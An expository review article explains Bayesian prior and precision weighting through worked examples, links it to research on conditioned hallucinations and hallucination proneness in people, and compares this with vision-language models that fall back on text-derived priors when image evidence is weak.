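# When priors overwhelm weak evidence in human perception and in vision-language models

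## How priors, evidence and precision combine

Bayesian theories of perception treat seeing as a kind of estimation. The light that reaches the eye is seldom enough to identify what is out there, so according to these theories the brain combines the signal with its expectations and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Many proponents of predictive processing, the best-known of these theories, explain hallucinations (percepts without a corresponding stimulus) as the result of the brain giving too much weight to expectations when sensory input is poor or missing.

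Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and produce text. Some of their errors resemble those in human perception. Given a blurred photograph, a picture of something unusual, or no picture at all, a VLM may give the answer that its training made likely. Bayes' rule might describe both the human and the model errors. This comparison concerns computations and reports, and does not require a model to have any experience of seeing.

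A *prior* is what an observer favours before taking the present evidence into account. ("Observer" is the usual word in this literature for anything that forms an estimate, whether a person or a program.) The *posterior* is the belief that results from combining the prior with the evidence. *Precision* is the reliability of a signal, formally the inverse of its variance: a measurement that scatters with a standard deviation of 2 metres has a variance of 4 and a precision of 0.25. Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026), in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, give the rule for combining them in its general form:

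posterior ∝ P(observation | state) × P(state)

The last term is the prior. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the world were in that state.

### Estimating a quantity

Suppose someone looks out of a window into fog and estimates how far away a neighbour's car is. On past mornings, the car was 20 metres away on average, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. This morning it looks about 30 metres away.

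If the prior and the noise in the observation both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average. Mikhael, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, write it in terms of precisions, with μ₀ and λ₀ for the mean and precision of the prior, and m and λ for the observation and its precision:

posterior mean = (λ₀μ₀ + λm) / (λ₀ + λ)

posterior precision = λ₀ + λ

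The observation's share of the average is therefore λ / (λ₀ + λ). With the prior fixed at 20 metres and a precision of 0.25, thickening fog has this effect:

| Sensory standard deviation (m) | Sensory precision | Observation's share | Posterior mean (m) | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 28.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 22.0 | 3.20 |
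| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 20.4 | 3.85 |
| no signal | 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 4.00 |

As sensory precision falls to zero, the estimate returns to 20 metres and the variance to 4, the mean and variance of the prior. A correct observer in total fog still has a best guess, but is exactly as unsure as before looking. The observer can properly report "about 20 metres, give or take 2", but claiming to see the car clearly at 20 metres would break the rule, even if the car is there.

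A prior can also dominate good evidence without any error in reasoning. If the neighbour always parked within about 20 centimetres of the same spot, the prior would have a precision of 25, and even the clearest view in the table would move the estimate only to 20.4 metres. *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes*, which examined how people estimate where a ball came to rest, describes how the estimate depends entirely on sensory evidence when the prior is flat, and how a very narrow prior overwhelms that evidence.

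Using a prior can make estimates more accurate. In the row where the sensory standard deviation is 2 metres, the observation alone would give an average squared error of 4, and combining it with the prior halves that error. People also benefit from priors. In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, participants reproduced colours more accurately when past colours helped to predict the next one than when colours were uniformly random. Using a prior is therefore a fault only when an observer relies on it more than the reliability of the input warrants, or with more certainty than it supports.

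### Choosing between answers

Many questions ask for a choice instead of a number, and for two candidate answers Bayes' rule needs only addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log Bayes factor

The odds are the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the first answer were true than if the second were. Its logarithm measures the strength of the evidence and is zero when the input favours neither answer.

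An observer deciding whether a photographed banana is yellow or green might start with prior odds of 9 to 1 for yellow, which is +2.2 in natural logarithms. A sharp photograph of a green banana might be 20 times more probable if the banana is green than if it is yellow, which contributes −3.0. The sum is −0.8, so green wins with a probability of 69%. If the photograph is blurred until it is only twice as probable under green, it contributes −0.7, the sum is +1.5, and yellow wins with 82%. Without a photograph, only the prior remains, and yellow has a probability of 90%. Blurring the photograph changes the answer even though the prior and the rule for combining it with the evidence stay the same. An observer who calls the blurred green banana yellow has reasoned correctly from the available information.

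Precision enters this version through the Bayes factor. Suppose the car in the fog can only be 20 or 30 metres away, and again looks 30 metres away. For Gaussian noise, the log Bayes factor in favour of 30 is then 50 times the sensory precision. It is 3.1 when the standard deviation is 4 metres, 0.5 when it is 10, and zero when there is no signal. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, use the log-odds form because, in a choice between answers, a less reliable source already supplies weaker evidence and so needs no separate discount.

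The posterior alone doesn't show how much of it came from the prior and how much from the evidence. An observer who has seen nothing can be 90% sure that a banana is yellow because bananas usually are. Another observer can start at even odds, see a picture that favors yellow by a Bayes factor of 9, and also end at 90%. To know that there was no picture, an observer has to make a separate inference about the input, which the sum above does not include.

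### What "precision" can refer to

In the fog example, the observer knew how unreliable the view was. Real observers have to estimate that, and their estimates can be wrong. In *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023) give the example of someone who drives too confidently because they overestimate how much their old glasses sharpen their sight. In their experiments, people likewise felt surer about identical moving dots when they expected a strong signal, but were not measurably more accurate.

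Mikhael and colleagues extend the Gaussian rule to observers who misjudge their sensory precision. They define c as the observer's estimate of that precision divided by its true value, so a calibrated observer has c = 1. The observation's share becomes cλ / (cλ + λ₀), and the average squared error is smallest at c = 1. With a true sensory standard deviation of 2 metres, the calibrated observer has an average squared error of 2. Overestimating the sensory precision fourfold raises the error to 2.72, and in this example underestimating it fourfold has the same effect.

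The two miscalibrated observers differ in how sure they are. The one who overrates the senses takes the posterior variance to be 0.8, far below the true error. The one who underrates them takes it to be 3.2, which is too cautious. This bears on any theory that explains hallucination by strong priors, because there are two ways for a prior to gain influence:

- An observer underrates the senses fourfold. The car that looks 30 metres away goes down as 22 metres away, with a believed variance of 3.2.
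- An observer judges the senses correctly but takes the prior to be four times as precise as it is. The estimate is again 22 metres, but the believed variance is 0.8.

These observers give identical estimates, so only their stated certainty distinguishes them. Distrusting the senses cannot by itself make an observer more certain than the prior already was. At least in this simple model, a false percept held with conviction therefore fits an inflated prior better than it fits distrust of the senses.

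A signal's influence is separate from both its true reliability and the observer's estimate of that reliability. Barua and colleagues represent this influence by multiplying each source's log Bayes factor by an *integration weight*, where a weight of one is calibrated. If the sharp photograph of the green banana has a weight of one half, its contribution shrinks from −3.0 to −1.5. The total is then +0.7, and the answer is yellow, with a probability of 67%. But a calibrated observer looking at a moderately blurred photograph, with a Bayes factor of about 4.5, would give the same answer with the same probability. To distinguish weak evidence from underweighted evidence, one must first measure the strength of each source on its own.

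In the two-place version of the car example, an observer who misjudges sensory precision by a factor of c also multiplies the log Bayes factor by c, so a wrong estimate of reliability would produce a weight other than one. However, such a weight does not prove that a system misjudged reliability, because a fixed preference for text over images would also produce unequal weights, without any estimate of reliability.

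Confidence is easy to confuse with these ideas. Shaw and colleagues distinguish a signal's estimated reliability, which is used during inference, from a person's later judgement of how good their decision was.

### Predictive processing

Bayes' rule determines what the answer should be, and predictive processing proposes how a brain could reach it. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) traces the proposal from Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea of perception as unconscious inference, through predictive coding, a data-compression technique from 1955, to models of the retina in the 1980s and the visual cortex in the 1990s. The philosopher Andy Clark introduced the name "predictive processing" in 2013 for a broader theory in which action also serves prediction.

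On this account, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas. The lower areas compare each prediction with their input and send back the difference, the *prediction error*, which the higher areas use to revise their estimate. Before this revision, the brain multiplies each error by its estimated precision, which sets how much the error matters, as the review *Predictive Coding* (2021) describes.

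In the fog example, this procedure arrives at the weighted average. The estimate starts at the prior of 20 metres, which has a precision of 0.25. The observation of 30 metres has a precision of 1, and its initial error of 10 metres pushes the estimate up. As the estimate rises, the sensory error shrinks and the distance from the prior grows. The estimate settles at 28 metres, where the two are equal once each is multiplied by its precision (2 × 1 = 8 × 0.25). This matches the first row of the table. If the sensory precision is zero, the observation has no effect and the estimate stays at 20 metres.

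Friston and Parr locate the multiplication in the gain, or responsiveness, of the cells that carry prediction errors. They compare this gain to a volume control and to the gain in a Kalman filter, the standard engineering method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. The brain has to estimate precision as well as content, and in their scheme it estimates precision from the size of past errors. In this theory, that estimate can be wrong even when the eyes and stored knowledge are working properly. Friston and Parr describe hallucination as inferring that something is there when it is not, and they attribute such false inferences to faulty precision weighting.

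Researchers have not settled how much of this the brain does. *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors*, although sympathetic to the theory, calls for detailed descriptions of the circuits that would carry predictions and precision. Alotaibi (2026), in *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, raises the more basic worry that the framework may be flexible enough to explain almost any result. The arithmetic does not depend on whether the theory is right, since people could weigh evidence by its reliability through some other mechanism.

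### How a vision-language model reaches an answer

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a typical VLM into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the encoder is a network of about 400 million parameters that takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The encoder cuts the image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, and converts the resulting 256 items into the same format as the *tokens*, the words and pieces of words, that the language model processes.

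The image tokens and the question's tokens then form a single sequence, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes for the widely used LLaVA design. The language model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. When asked about the banana, the model assigns some probability to "yellow" and some to "green". Researchers who apply Bayes' rule to a VLM use the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities in place of the posterior log-odds.

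According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. Some recent models have no separate visual encoder. Gemma 4 12B, for example, feeds patches of pixels straight to the language model, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026).

The prior comes from the language model's training. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text to predict each next token from the ones before, and usually connect it to images later. By then it already assigns probabilities to "yellow" and "green" after a question about a banana, and it does so with or without an image. The model's preference between the two answers when it is given only the question is called the *text-only margin*, and serves as a measure of its prior. This preference reflects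 what people write, which may not match how common things are in the world or in photographs.

Language models can learn a good deal about the visible world from text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models of equal size, each on one kind of text, and then connected each to a vision encoder. On the questions that depended most on vision, the best models were those trained on text rich in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or in visual description, such as writing about food and the arts. The researchers also found that language models can do some visual tasks without ever receiving an image. This knowledge is useful, but it also makes a fluent answer poor evidence that the model used the picture.

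The word "prior" has different meanings in this literature. Han and colleagues use "visual priors" to mean implicit knowledge, and they explicitly exclude the sense of a Bayesian prior distribution. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines a "language prior" as the model's reliance on statistical patterns in text. This definition combines the strength of the model's initial preference with the weight it gives the image, which the log-odds form separates. For example, a model may have a strong text-only margin and still answer from the image whenever the image is clear.

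*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* measured how much better, on average, models predict a text when they also have the matching image. The gain was 0.19 nats (the unit used in the banana example) for the older LLaVA-1.5, which receives images at low resolution, and between 0.53 and 0.76 nats for Gemma 4 12B, depending on the version and settings. These averages include many words that the preceding words already make predictable, so they don't measure how strongly an image favours one answer to one question.

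A standard VLM has no explicit variable for precision. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists three modules (a vision encoder, a merging step and a language model), and none of them is designed to pass on an estimate of how reliable the image is. In Gemma 3, a sharp photograph and a badly blurred one each become 256 tokens. The numbers inside the tokens differ, and the language model may have learned to respond to the difference, but no component is designed to represent it. Even among machine-learning networks modelled on predictive coding, the large majority hold precision constant throughout training, according to *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026).

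Friston and Parr point to work that interprets attention heads, the components of a language model that set how strongly each token draws on the others, as estimates of precision. This interpretation is possible, but ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the right token, not for matching its attention to the reliability of the image. Researchers have to infer whether a VLM tracks reliability, either from its activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer) or from how its answers change as the input gets worse. Barua and colleagues used answers, asking each question with no evidence, with one source and with both, then fitting the weights that best connected the results. These weights describe how a model's answers change, but two models with the same weights could still differ in whether they internally represent that an image is blurred.

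## How expectation produces percepts in people when input is poor

According to the strong-prior account, people hallucinate when an expectation is so precise that it determines what they perceive with little or no sensory input. Corlett, Horga and colleagues base this account on two laboratory findings in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors* (2018). Strong expectations can make healthy people perceive things that are not there, and people who hallucinate in daily life are more susceptible to this effect. Most of the experiments concern hearing because voices are prominent among the hallucinations of psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that occurs in illnesses such as schizophrenia.

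If the account is right, expectation should matter most when the input is weakest, just as the prior determined the colour of the blurred banana but not of the sharp one. A general tendency to answer "yes" would not necessarily show this pattern.

### Hearing a tone that is not there

In 1941 the psychologist D. G. Ellson reported that people who repeatedly saw something while hearing a sound could come to hear the sound when it was absent. Powers, Mathys and Corlett revived this approach in *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (2017), adding brain imaging and a computational model.

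The researchers first measured each participant's threshold for a 1,000-hertz tone in white noise, the loudness at which the person detects it about three times in four. They used the same measurements to estimate which quieter tones the person would detect about half or a quarter of the time. Participants then completed 12 blocks of 30 trials. A checkerboard flashed on every trial, and in the early blocks a tone at threshold usually came with it, so participants learned to expect a tone with the checkerboard. In later blocks the tones became quieter and were more often missing. On each trial participants pressed a button to report whether they had heard a tone, and held it down longer the surer they were.

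A *conditioned hallucination* is a "yes" response on a trial without a tone. The white noise continues on those trials, so the participant's input is poor but not missing.

The 59 participants belonged to four groups, which separated hearing voices from having an illness that needs treatment:

| | Hears voices daily | Does not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
| No diagnosed illness | 15 | 15 |

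The voice-hearers without a diagnosis explained their voices in metaphysical terms, and Scientific American describes them as psychics. Including them matters because patients who hear voices may differ from healthy people in many other ways, such as medication.

All four groups reported some tones that were not there. People who heard voices daily reported these tones more often than people who did not, whether or not they had a diagnosis (F(1,55) = 19.59, p < 0.0001). Kafadar, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis*, used the same task with young people who had early signs of psychosis but had never had a psychotic disorder. The 12 at-risk participants reported a tone on a median of 16% of the no-tone trials, compared with 5% for 12 controls.

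In the 2017 experiment, voice-hearers and other participants detected tones at threshold about equally often. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or at its quietest, where expectation should have the most influence under the strong-prior account. Voice-hearers were also more confident in their false reports, although this difference was less certain statistically (p = 0.045). As in the fog example, this unwarranted confidence fits an inflated prior better than distrust of the senses.

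Researchers cannot tell from a button press whether someone heard a tone or guessed. To look for a difference, Powers and colleagues located the areas of auditory cortex that became more active as real tones grew louder. On no-tone trials, these areas were more active when participants reported a tone than when they correctly reported none. False reports also engaged other regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The pattern resembled the one in an earlier meta-analysis of people scanned while they hallucinated voices.

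This suggests that something sensory accompanied the false reports, though activity might also have risen because participants were listening harder on those trials. Brain responses during conditioned hallucinations did not differ significantly between the groups. The imaging therefore helps establish what a conditioned hallucination is but does less to explain why voice-hearers have more of them.

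Other experiments provide mixed evidence on whether such reports are percepts. According to *Dynamic predictive templates in perception*, false alarms in detection experiments have specific perceptual content that participants would be unlikely to produce by guessing. But *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes an older experiment whose participants believed their jobs depended on their accuracy. They reported more conditioned hallucinations than participants in a similar experiment without that pressure. According to the review, the pressure may have changed only their readiness to report.

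### What the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter estimates

To estimate how much each person relied on expectation, Powers and colleagues fitted a model called the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter (HGF) to the participants' answers. The HGF describes a learner who holds three beliefs and revises them from trial to trial:

- whether a tone is present on this trial
- how strongly the checkerboard predicts a tone
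- how changeable that association is (its *volatility*).

The second belief supplies an expectation for the next trial. The model combines this expectation with the sound. A separate response stage, which includes random noise, then turns the result into a "yes" or a "no". Fitting the model means searching for the parameter values that best reproduce one person's sequence of answers.

The parameter for prior weight is ν (nu). At ν = 1, expectation and observation have equal weight, and above 1 expectation has more. Unlike an integration weight of 1, ν = 1 does not necessarily mean the weighting is calibrated, because the right balance depends on how reliable the two sources are.

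If ν is the ratio of the two weights, the combination is:

belief in a tone = (ν × expectation + input) / (ν + 1)

The input runs from 0 when there is no tone to 0.75 for a tone at threshold. With some illustrative values, the formula gives:

| Listener | No tone | 25% tone | 50% tone | 75% tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation 0.6, ν = 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Expectation 0.6, ν = 3 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
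| Expectation 0.8, ν = 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Raising ν from 1 to 3 increases the belief in an absent tone by half but slightly lowers the belief in the loudest one. A stronger expectation with the same ν adds 0.10 to the belief at every loudness. The two kinds of "strong prior" therefore affect behaviour differently, and the voice-hearers' excess of false reports at the quiet end of the range resembles the effect of raising ν.

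Consistent with this, Powers and colleagues found a higher fitted ν in people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis (F(1,55) = 13.96, p < 0.001). The noise in the response stage did not differ between groups. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the association between checkerboard and tone was changing.

Synaesthesia, in which one sensation regularly evokes another (a letter may always look red), is a case of stronger expectation. In *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts differ*, del Rio, Kafadar and colleagues (2024) gave the task to 66 synaesthetes and expected them to respond like people who hallucinate. Instead, the synaesthetes reported more tones than controls by a similar margin at every loudness. In the HGF, stronger and more persistent expectations explained this difference, with no convincing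 evidence of a higher ν. The data were too weak to establish that ν was the same in both groups, but they do show that people can expect something strongly without overweighting that expectation.

It is less clear what a high ν means. Because ν is a ratio, it rises if the prior gains weight or if the senses lose it. Kafadar and colleagues' data illustrate the difficulty. These are the median rates at which their participants reported a tone:

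| Group | No tone | 25% tone | 50% tone | 75% tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk of psychosis | 16% | 41% | 74% | 92% |
| Controls | 5% | 28% | 81% | 94% |

The at-risk group's answers depend less on the loudness of the tone, just as in the second row of the HGF example. But people who simply hear faint tones less well would also respond more alike to tone and noise. (In this small sample only the no-tone difference was statistically significant, and the difference in ν was a trend.)

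ν is also not independent of the behaviour it is meant to explain, because researchers estimate it from the same button presses that they count as conditioned hallucinations. In *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors*, Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.70 between ν and conditioned hallucinations. This shows that the model describes the behaviour sensibly, but it is weak evidence for a cause.

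### Replications and links to recent symptoms

*Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (2022) is the largest comparison of people who hallucinate (249) with people who do not (209). Rates of conditioned hallucination were more closely related to how often people had hallucinated recently than to how often they had at their worst. Forty of those who hallucinated took the test again later. When the frequency of their hallucinations had changed, their conditioned hallucinations and estimated prior weight had changed too. This is some of the better evidence for the account because it compares each person with themselves, so stable differences such as education cannot explain the result. It does not show whether prior weight drives the symptoms or the symptoms alter how people do the task.

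Benrimoh and colleagues replaced the tone with a voice speaking a nonsense word such as "dob", and tested 88 people online who reported no psychotic illness. Those with more severe recent hallucinatory experiences had more conditioned hallucinations and a higher ν (correlation of 0.28 for both). General proneness to hallucinations, measured by questionnaire, was not related to ν.

In the same experiment, participants who were prone to hallucinations or had had them recently needed a voice to be louder to detect it. The more prone participants detected even this louder voice less often during the main task, and were less confident when they did. Benrimoh and colleagues interpret this as reduced sensory precision, and note that ν alone does not give the absolute weight of either source. Their analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

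A larger experiment with tones supports the link to ν but not the sensory deficit. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested 447 people and preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses. Half the participants saw spiders instead of the checkerboard and half saw flowers, which made no overall difference to how often they heard absent tones. People more prone to hallucinations had more conditioned hallucinations, were more confident in them and had a higher ν. These effects were small. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in proneness went with an increase of about 0.13 standard deviations in ν. Hearing thresholds were unrelated to proneness (r = 0.06).

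Anxious people in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern. They had fewer conditioned hallucinations, were less confident in them, and had a lower ν, even though anxiety and proneness to hallucinations tended to occur together. General distress is therefore unlikely to explain the link with proneness. The sensory deficit may be specific to speech, or it may be a chance result from a smaller sample.

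Contrary to other findings, *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations* reports that participants more prone to hallucinations had fewer false positives for words they had learned to expect, although the statistical evidence for this reversal was uncertain. One explanation it offers is that conditioning made everyone expect the word so strongly that individual differences disappeared.

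*Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases* adds support from a task without faint sounds, in which people judged time intervals. People more prone to hallucination relied too much on prior expectations, especially when the intervals varied widely. Wide variation makes past intervals a poor guide to the next one, so a calibrated observer would rely on them less.

### Separating sensitivity from willingness to report

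Someone may report more absent voices because they cannot tell voice from noise, or because they need little evidence before saying "yes". Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing *hits* ("yes" when there is a signal) with *false alarms* ("yes" when there is none):

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A listener with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has d′ = 2 and c = 0. Another with 93% hits and 31% false alarms is equally good at telling voice from noise (d′ = 2), but has a criterion of c = −0.5. A negative criterion, called *liberal*, means the listener tends to say "yes".

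*Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) combined 15 studies, with 1,391 participants, in which people listened for a voice in noise. Hallucinations were associated with a response bias about half a standard deviation more liberal (g = −0.56, 95% confidence interval −0.84 to −0.28). This association appeared both in patients and in people without a diagnosis. Sensitivity was slightly lower in hallucination-prone people without a diagnosis (g = −0.17), but not in patients, for whom there were only five studies. The results for response bias varied so much that a new study could plausibly find no effect or even a reversed one. Removing outliers and the smallest groups reduced the estimated effect to −0.39 but made the results much more consistent.

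These tasks do not condition participants to expect a sound. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* points out that patients who hallucinate report more signals even when the chance of a signal stays at one half, which suggests that they bring the bias with them. The bias could be a long-standing expectation of hearing voices or a habit of reporting them, and the criterion alone cannot distinguish the two.

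The way the criterion changes with the quality of the sound offers a further test. Suppose each sound leaves an impression of strength x, which averages 0 for noise and d′ for a signal, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The log Bayes factor in favour of a signal is then d′ × (x − d′/2). An ideal observer adds the prior log-odds and says "yes" if the total is above zero. This happens when x exceeds the midpoint between the two averages by more than:

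c = ln(P(noise) / P(signal)) / d′

In this formula, the prior changes the criterion but not the sensitivity, and its effect on the criterion grows as d′ shrinks. For an observer who thinks a signal is 1.5 times as likely as noise, the criterion is −0.2 when d′ is 2 and −0.8 when d′ is 0.5.

### Telling speech from noise

Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, collected data suited to this test. Their first experiment tested 92 people without a psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers split 100 recorded words into 16 frequency bands and replaced the sound in each band with noise that rose and fell in loudness as the original did. Most people can still understand the words at full clarity. Mixing the bands together lowers the clarity, and most people cannot make out the word at 60%, the lowest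 of the five levels. For half the words, the researchers also swapped the high and low bands, which keeps the sound similarly complex but makes it impossible to understand.

Participants heard each item at 60, 80, 90, 95 and 100% clarity, always in that order. Each time, they said whether there was a word, and if so, they typed it and rated their confidence. The researchers measured proneness with the Cardiff Anomalous Perceptions Scale (CAPS), a questionnaire on unusual perceptual experiences, and split participants into two groups at the median score.

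Sensitivity rose steeply with clarity in both groups, but less so in high scorers. Their average d′ was 1.01 at 95% clarity and 1.57 at full clarity, compared with 1.20 and 1.88 for low scorers. High scorers also had a lower criterion, averaging 0.69 across all clarity levels compared with 0.93 for low scorers. Both averages are positive, so listeners generally leaned towards "no", perhaps because they had to type a word if they answered "yes". High scorers leaned towards "yes" only at full clarity (c = −0.22), where low scorers were neutral (c = 0.02). The full-clarity averages correspond to false alarms on about 29% of the unintelligible sounds for high scorers and 17% for low scorers.

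Prone listeners were more inclined to hear speech, which seems to support the strong-prior account, but the gap between the groups' criteria did not vary measurably with clarity (p = 0.97 for the interaction).

The following calculation is not part of the study, but uses its published averages. Multiplying each group's criterion at full clarity by its d′ gives the prior that an ideal observer would need in order to behave that way. For high scorers the log-odds are −0.22 × 1.57 = −0.35, equivalent to believing that 59% of the sounds are speech. For low scorers they are 0.02 × 1.88 = 0.04, or 49%. If these priors stay fixed as the sound gets worse, the criteria should move apart:

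| Clarity | d′, low scorers | d′, high scorers | Predicted gap in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.88 | 1.57 | 0.24 (used to set the priors) |
| 95% | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| A lower level, with assumed d′ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The actual gap averaged 0.24 over the five levels, the same as at full clarity. With fixed priors the average would be larger, because d′ was lower at every other level. High scorers also leaned towards "no" at every level below 100%, whereas with fixed priors they should have leaned increasingly towards "yes" as clarity fell. The HGF's version of a strong prior has the same problem, because a higher ν also matters most when the input is weak.

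Batkovskyte and colleagues' results look more as if listeners applied a lower standard for what counts as speech and did not adjust it to the quality of the sound. The gap between the groups would then stay roughly constant as sound quality changed.

An account based only on priors also doesn't easily explain the difference in sensitivity, because an ideal observer's prior leaves d′ unchanged. The difference is largest at high clarity, where a prior should matter least. High scorers' d′ is 84% of low scorers' at both of the clearest levels, and a proportional loss would produce the largest difference when the sound is clear and almost none when nobody can tell speech from noise. Since d′ is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of sensory noise, a ratio of 0.84 corresponds to a sensory precision (the inverse of the variance) about 30% lower. This agrees with Benrimoh and colleagues'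 suggestion that prone people receive less reliable sensory evidence.

The experiment is too limited to refute the strong-prior account. The differences between the groups were modest, with p-values of 0.039 for sensitivity and just under 0.05 for criterion. CAPS scores were also highly skewed (median 21, mean 37), so the median split put people with few unusual experiences in the same high group as people with many. Reluctance to type a word could also hide part of the predicted widening, because the formula divides that reluctance by d′ too, which pushes the less sensitive group further towards "no". But the simplest version of the account, in which a fixed expectation of speech dominates as the signal fades, does not fit these data.

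### Self-generated and supplied expectations

Batkovskyte and colleagues' second experiment asked whether the source of an expectation matters. They recruited 100 new participants and analysed data from 98. On each of 80 trials, participants first heard a word at 60% clarity, and then heard a word at the five rising levels, typing what they heard each time. They acquired an expectation during the first presentation, in one of two ways:

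- **Supplied:** A written word appeared on the screen. Participants believed it was the guess of a speech-recognition program that was sometimes wrong. On half of these trials it matched the spoken word.
- **Self-generated:** Participants typed their own guess, which was correct only about 6% of the time. To make these guesses as reliable as the supplied words, the researchers had prepared recordings of 8,055 words in advance. On half of these trials they switched to a recording of whatever the participant had typed. On the other half they kept the original word, and excluded the few trials on which the guess was correct.

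Both kinds of expectation were therefore right half the time. When the expectation was wrong, the researchers measured how much more an answer resembled the spoken word than the expected one. This measure, the *shift index*, is positive when the answer is closer to the spoken word and negative when it is closer to the expected one.

Participants in general held on to their own wrong guesses longer than to wrong words on the screen. This doesn't by itself show that they weighted expectation against evidence incorrectly. When they had made a guess, they heard the same recording that had prompted it, so hearing it again at 60% clarity gave them little reason to change their minds. The written words had no such connection to what they had heard.

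The relationship between this tendency and CAPS scores, which bears on hallucination, depended on the source of the wrong expectation. Higher scorers stayed closer to their own wrong guesses (p = 0.012), but wrong words on the screen did not influence them measurably more than they influenced other people (p = 0.59). The difference between these two relationships was significant (p = 0.006). When the word on the screen was correct, higher scorers identified the spoken word less accurately, which suggests that they made less use of the help. Poorer hearing alone would not readily explain this pattern, since it should make people slower to abandon any wrong expectation, whether it came from their own guess or from the screen.

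The effects were again small. An increase of 60 points on the CAPS, about one standard deviation, lowered the shift index for self-generated guesses by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Higher scorers were also less accurate when their own guess was wrong, but this link was not significantly stronger than the link between CAPS scores and accuracy when the word on the screen was wrong. People more prone to delusions also relied more on their own guesses, so the effect may not be specific to hallucination.

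If the result holds up, "strong priors" is too general a description. A person who gives all expectations too much weight should follow a supplied word as readily as their own guess. Batkovskyte and colleagues propose that hallucination-prone people overestimate the precision of expectations they generate themselves and underestimate the precision of those that others provide. This would help explain why hallucinations persist when other people contradict them. It also connects the account to older work on how people distinguish what they imagined from what they perceived.

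But hallucination-prone people do not always neglect outside information. *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types* reports that they were better than others at using prior knowledge to pick out figures hidden in ambiguous images. Batkovskyte and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own participants knew the written word might be wrong, while the information in the image experiments was clearly reliable. They propose testing this by changing how accurate listeners believe the written words to be, or by telling them after each trial whether the word was right. If prone listeners still neglected words they knew to be reliable, reasonable doubt about the program would not fully explain the neglect.

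## Where the strong-prior account of hallucination is disputed

Someone who hears a nonexistent voice in noise may expect voices too strongly or give too little weight to what their ears detect. The strong-prior account emphasises the first possibility, but many experiments cannot distinguish it from the second. Other researchers argue that priors in psychosis are too weak, that the brain counts the same evidence more than once, or that some hallucinations come from overexcitable neurons.

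### What judgements of content leave open

In the fog example, the estimated distance depends only on the ratio between the two precisions. If an observer gives a precision of 0.25 to both the prior of 20 metres and the observation of 30 metres, the estimate is 25 metres, with a variance of 2. Doubling both precisions to 0.5 leaves the estimate at 25 metres but reduces the variance to 1.

The same happens with choices. For the blurred green banana, the prior contributed +2.2 to the log-odds of yellow and the photograph contributed −0.7, so the observer was 82% sure that the banana was yellow. Doubling both contributions doesn't change the answer, but it raises the observer's certainty to 95%.

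An experimenter who records only what people report can find out how much weight they give to expectation relative to their senses, but not whether they overrate expectation or discount their senses.

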